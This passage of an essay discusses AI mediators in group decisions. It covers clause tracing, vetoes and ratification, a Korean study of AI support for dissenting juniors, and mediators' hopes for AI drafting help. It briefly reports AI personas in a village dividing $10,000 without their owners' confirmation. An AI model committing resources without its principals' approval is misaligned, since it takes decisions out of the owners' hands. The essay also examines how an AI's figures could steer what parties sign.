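A mediator could also suppress dissent by never inviting it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of AI models that looks for errors in other models' reasoning. To keep the panel's AI moderator from becoming "a covert extra juror", the design lets it see only the jurors' discussion, never the material under review. A facilitator that manages turns in a meeting could work under similar restrictions, but a mediator that drafts a plan has to read everything.

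### Challenges, vetoes and votes

Zaghouani's proposal goes further by giving participants ways to change a draft. The software would link each clause to the opinions behind it. To test a link, it would rewrite the clause without that opinion, a step called knockout regeneration. If "ball games end at seven" disappears without the nurse's opinion, the clause probably came from her. The test could fail if two residents had made the same point, because the clause would remain when either opinion was removed.

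Participants could challenge three clauses per round, or slightly more if they belonged to an under-represented group, and the software would offer other wordings. A human facilitator could veto any text by giving a written reason. If perhaps 20 per cent of participants objected, the group would have to reconsider. A random selection of participants would then review the draft before everyone voted on it, with a minimum turnout.

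Among twelve households, 20 per cent means three, so the teacher could challenge a clause about the lime tree but could not on his own force the group to reconsider. The links could also make people less frank. The nurse might not mention a health problem if her neighbours could trace a clause back to her.

Zaghouani acknowledges that his framework has no results yet. The 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine tested criticism and redrafting, but not tracing, vetoes or a binding vote. He estimates that a five-condition trial of the framework would cost $11,000 to $15,000, although one that accounted for similarity among members of the same group would cost more.

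### When dissent is risky

A right to object may not help people who are afraid to use it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways an AI might help. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluations. The groups made business decisions, such as whom to promote. The instructions pushed seniors towards a safe choice and juniors towards a bold one.

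Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI made its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also write to the AI privately, and it would paraphrase the message and post it as its own. Only the junior knew about this relay. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
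|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychological safety** | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| **Feeling marginalised** | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| **Overall experience** | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, contrary to what Lee and colleagues had expected. Some seniors said they ignored the AI because it wasn't a person, and one junior felt dismissed when the message containing their argument was ignored. Juniors with the relay wrote more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

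The juniors were happier with the counterarguments alone, yet about 80 per cent of decisions across the experiment still followed the seniors' preference. The AI may have improved the juniors' experience without giving them much more influence. The seniors' ratings barely changed between conditions, so averaging all four members' ratings would have hidden much of the juniors' discomfort with the relay.

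Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview, edit and approve the AI's paraphrase, and requiring the group to respond to a counterargument before it decides. They have not tested either idea. The second seems more promising for the courtyard, because the teacher's neighbours already know that he objects to felling the tree but have not answered his objection.

### What ratification can and cannot protect

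Of the 21 professional mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, 16 were interested in an AI that could support a session without taking over. Ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one of them said could take seven hours. One mediator stressed that an AI may suggest options but only the parties can decide.

Ratification keeps that decision with the parties, but an AI can still influence what they are willing to sign. A divorce mediator hoped that an AI would tell overconfident clients how likely they were to do better elsewhere, which she felt unable to do herself. If the AI tells a husband that he has a 20 per cent chance of winning in court, he will expect less from going to court and accept less in a settlement. If his real chance is 40 per cent, he may willingly sign a poor deal. The parties should therefore be able to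 see how the AI reached such a figure and get a second opinion.

Consent also doesn't make a deal fair. Another mediator described clients leaving violent marriages who knowingly gave up claims they might have won in court to get out quickly. Refusing to let them sign might have harmed them more. A vote or signature protects people best when they have time, advice and a tolerable alternative.

Sometimes nobody asks for approval, as when the village's AI personas divided $10,000 without their owners' confirmation. A right to withdraw can correct such mistakes, but withdrawing does more harm once other people have acted on the agreement. The association could give everyone a week to withdraw before the family pays for the nurse's windows, then review the hours for ball games after one summer.

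Residents could also choose between mediators. This would help if one AI were clearly worse than another, but not if all the models were biased in the same direction. The family and the nurse might each look for the AI most likely to favour them, so both should have to agree on one before they see any draft.

### Objections that remain

These checks would largely answer the complaint that nobody can see an AI mediator's influence. They would help much less with decisions people make before the mediator starts. For example, an auditor who reruns the mediator on twelve opinions about where to put a playground will not discover that the neighbours were not invited, or that the question assumed there would be a playground.

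The view that people must reach agreement themselves also remains partly unanswered. A real vote gives the residents authority over the text, and challenging a clause takes more thought than ranking drafts. But if the software handles every challenge, the father still never has to explain to the nurse why the children need the extra half hour.

An audit also can't determine which outcome is right. Groups without an AI have their own biases, such as deferring to whoever talks most. If groups with an AI spend five points more on playgrounds, the AI may have steered them, or it may have helped quiet parents be heard. The residents would have to judge which happened, and some would probably base their judgment on whether they wanted a playground.
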